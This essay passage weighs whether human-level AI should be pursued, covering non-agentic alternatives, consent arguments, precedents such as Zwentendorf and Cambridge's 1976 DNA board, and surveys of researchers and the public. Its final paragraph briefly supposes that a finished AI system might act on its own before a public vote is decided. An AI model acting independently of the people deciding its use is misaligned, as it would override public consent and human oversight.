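Producing proofs, forecasts, diagnoses and ideas for experiments often requires wide knowledge, and OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that general models will be much better at it than a collection of specialised programs. This work doesn't require a system that acts alone. A capable Predictor could provide most of these benefits if LawZero can build one, but until then the general models have the better record.

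Workers can bargain only while employers need them, so people who want AI to raise wages have a reason to avoid full human-level AI. Having machines do all the work would require AI close to human level, along with a way to share income other than wages.

Medicine falls between these cases. Amodei hopes that millions of AI researchers will speed up biology, but they would work much more slowly if humans had to approve every step. When a clinical trial takes five years, though, a week of human checking adds little delay. A non-agentic system could therefore provide a good part of the speedup in fields where experiments are slow, but much less in fields where thinking takes most of the time.

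Defence against other people's dangerous AI is the hardest benefit to get from a system that only answers questions, because an attack on a computer network can succeed before anyone reads its answer. Defenders would need software that acts at once, though it could be a narrow agent that can only isolate infected machines.

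## Who should choose the goal?

Whoever decides which systems to build also decides how much danger to accept for the sake of new medicines, mathematical proofs or cheaper office work. So far a few companies have mostly made that decision for everyone. The argument from consent is that people who would bear a grave risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it.

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's leaders may not decide alone to expose billions of people to a risk of death, even if they are right that the odds are favourable.

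Taken literally, the argument that everyone put at risk must agree would let any one of eight billion people forbid almost anything, including driving, which endangers strangers without asking them. People tolerate traffic because the danger is small, most of them benefit from driving, and legislatures set the rules. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is about one in 8,500, whereas the lower of the two estimates of catastrophe that Soares contrasted is 5%, or one in 20.

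A more reasonable version requires collective consent, through a process that represents the people at risk. The Statement on Superintelligence makes a similar demand for strong public support. Requiring collective consent does not rule out building AGI, because a public that had heard the evidence might agree to it.

### Votes, governments and future people

People have voted on some technologies, though defenders of the laboratories can point out that nobody voted on the steam engine or the internet. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. In 2005 Swiss voters imposed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops.

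The closest precedent comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in July 1976 the city council halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT that combined DNA from different species. The council appointed a board of residents who were not specialists to hear from scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed the following February. The residents understood enough to make a sensible decision, and the delay lasted about seven months.

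A stronger reply is that elected governments can already pass laws against dangerous research, and voters can remove them if they don't. Britain's government rejected the superintelligence bill, and Congress has not passed the American one. Supporters of a ban may dislike these outcomes, but elected bodies did have the chance to decide.

But these governments answer only to their own voters, who vote on whole programmes rather than on AI alone. The United States has most of the leading laboratories but about 4% of the world's people. A farmer in Kenya would bear the same risk of extinction as a Californian but cannot vote in American or British elections. An international agreement would represent more people, though many of the governments signing it would be unelected.

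The interests of people who would benefit from AGI also count. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a much higher risk than a healthy twenty-year-old would, and a ban would harm that patient without their consent. People not yet born can't vote, and their interests can support either side. They might miss out on a better life if development is delayed, or never live if AGI causes human extinction.

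This reply shows that waiting isn't a neutral option that everyone has agreed to. But a public that chose to wait could change its mind at the next election, while nobody could reverse an extinction. Some people would die before the public changed its mind, so this difference supports a temporary delay better than a permanent ban.

### What AI researchers said in early 2025

Signatures on a letter, such as the one laboratory staff published in July 2026, show how many people agree with a text but not what share of their colleagues do. A survey can give a better estimate of that share. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scholarly societies, ran one for a report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers, led by the association's president, Francesca Rossi, worked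 on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and 53% came from North America. Critics of AGI most often quote the result that 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", while the other 23% chose AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) repeat this wording with approval in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, citing the survey as one that asked scientists to reflect on their own field.

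Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, by one of the researchers who argued against AGI as a "north-star" goal, presents the 77% as support for better-defined goals. The result doesn't quite show that. Respondents apparently had to choose between the two options, since the shares add up to 100%, but many people want both. OpenAI, for instance, promises safe and beneficial AGI in its Charter. The first option also contains the word "acceptable", and few people would admit to preferring an unacceptable risk. The result is therefore good evidence that most respondents would not pursue AGI regardless of danger, but weak evidence that they would give it up.

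Their other answers support this reading. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until people had ways to control such systems fully. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes this majority as people who either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. A researcher in the second group might well want a halt if it could work. In addition, 82% thought AGI should belong to the public even if private companies developed it. Many respondents therefore wanted the research to continue but did not want companies to own the result.

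These figures probably come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, where AAAI warns of self-selection bias. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%, match whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that about a third of the sample answered. If a similar number answered the questions on AGI, the 77% would be about 123 people. Chance alone could move that figure by six or seven points either way, which would still leave a clear majority. Self-selection is a greater concern, because people with strong opinions are more likely to respond and nobody can calculate the resulting error from the answers.

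According to the ethics chapter, 74% of respondents favoured education as a way to make AI safer, 72% favoured technical research and 61% regulation, which gives some idea of whom they trusted to deal with the dangers. Most (56%) also wanted people who study present harms to coordinate more with those who study long-term risks.

IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Rossi, who works at the company, as saying that people mean different things by AGI, and that if the term implies replacing human intelligence, AI should augment that intelligence instead.

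### A forecast that has aged

Seventy-six per cent of the association's respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented this doubt as a judgement that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. But the question was only about whether scaling would work, and a person could think it would work and still wish nobody would try it.

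The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports that over 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need a large contribution from symbolic AI, which uses explicit logical rules. In AAAI's own figures, 61.8% said symbolic AI's share would have to be at least half.

All these answers date from early 2025 or before. General language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from a single model. This counts heavily against the claim about symbolic AI, though software based on formal logic checked many of the proofs.

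The 76% who were sceptical in early 2025 may not have been wrong. People still dispute whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and much of the improvement came from better memory and from training that rewards successful results, which may not count as "scaling up". But the sceptics answered before they could have seen any of this, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

### Different questions, different worries

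O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they analysed came from about 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

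Only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk when asked which one thing most worried them about AI. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%), and 4% named alignment and control, which was a separate category. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

An earlier survey seems to contradict them. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group concerned with extreme risks, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objects in the article that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

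The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and online fraud is certain could answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "malicious use" to the London team. Dietterich has a point, because asking for a probability suggests that there is something to estimate. But a question that allows only one worry leaves out a respondent's second and third. Neither survey included a question about whether researchers should aim for human-level AI.

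O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their respondents with the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in an official 2023 survey. The two groups agreed much more about the harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. They differed mainly over the benefits, with 36% of the public expecting AI to do nothing good for people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

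### What the public says about superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the most detailed public poll on building such systems. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The institute published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three days before it released its Statement on Superintelligence.

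Older polls asked about similar systems in other ways. GovAI (2019), a research centre then at Oxford, asked Americans in 2018 about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a poll on preventing superintelligence.

| Poll | What it asked Americans | Result |
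|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | Do you support or oppose developing machines that beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks? | 31% support, 27% oppose |
| Poll reported by PC Gamer | Should legislation prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build expert-level AI? | 17% never; 40% not until it is provably safe and controllable |
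| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until it is provably safe and controllable |

Poll results seem to depend heavily on which answers people can choose. In the poll reported by PC Gamer, 63% backed legislation to prevent superintelligence. The institute let people choose "not until it is safe" as well as "never", and only 17% chose "never" for expert-level AI. The polls were taken at different times and asked about different levels of AI, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But many people who would support a ban in a yes-or-no question might prefer a conditional delay if given that option.

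The institute's 64% for superhuman AI combines these two positions, so it can't show how many people would support the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want. The condition is easy to agree with, because hardly anyone wants developers to release something unsafe. But no known method can prove in advance that such a system is safe, so a government that took the condition literally might have to stop development indefinitely. The figures don't show how many respondents realised this.

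Respondents can also agree with several policies at once. In the same poll, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, or they may have been agreeing with any policy that sounded cautious.

The institute cites two polls from spring 2025 that asked about AI in general. Quinnipiac University found that 44% expected more harm than good and 38% the reverse. In YouGov's poll, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 29% a positive one. YouGov presumably offered a middle answer, which some mild optimists would have chosen.

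Reports of the results can blur the question further. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the Statement's signatories wanted to suspend the development of AGI, although the Statement is about superintelligence. The institute's summary describes its respondents as opposed to "human-level AI systems" for now, but its questions used "expert-level".

The institute campaigns on the issue and so has an interest in how its poll questions are worded, but other evidence also shows public caution. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, based on American opinion in 2023, found great concern about the pace of development and support for bans to slow it. In the institute's poll, only 5% wanted developers to build either kind of AI as quickly as possible. Even if the question's wording had halved the true share, nine in ten Americans would not have chosen that option.

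### What a majority can decide

No poll can show whether human-level AI is the right goal. Part of that question is factual, since a catastrophe doesn't become less likely just because most people think it is unlikely. Researchers know more than the public about how AI systems work and fail, although they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The other part is how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit. A machine-learning expert has no more authority on this question than a nurse or a bus driver, so surveys of researchers should not count for more on it than surveys of anyone else.

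The public seems willing to let scientists make many of the decisions about AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies very close behind. But scientists might not choose what the public wants. Most Americans in the poll favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, while most respondents to the AAAI's survey rejected a halt to AGI research until people could fully control it. The two questions are similar enough that the answers suggest a real difference of opinion.

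*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It surveyed about 250 AI researchers and 360 members of the public on whether governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, meaning feelings or sensations of their own. On a scale that apparently ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the researchers averaged −0.91 and the public −0.13. Researchers may object more to a ban because they understand the technology better, or because it would end some of their work.

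O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to hold a wider dialogue with the public. One way would be a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence over several weekends before making recommendations. Its members could question both Amodei and Soares and ask what "proven safe" would require, which poll respondents cannot do. An assembly would give better evidence of informed consent than any poll so far, but it would represent only the country that held it unless other countries took part.

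The body choosing the goal would also have to meet before the system is finished. Austrians could vote against a nuclear power station after engineers had finished it, because an unused reactor stays where it is. A thief can copy a finished AI system in hours, and if the people who fear it most are right, the system might act on its own before a vote was decided.
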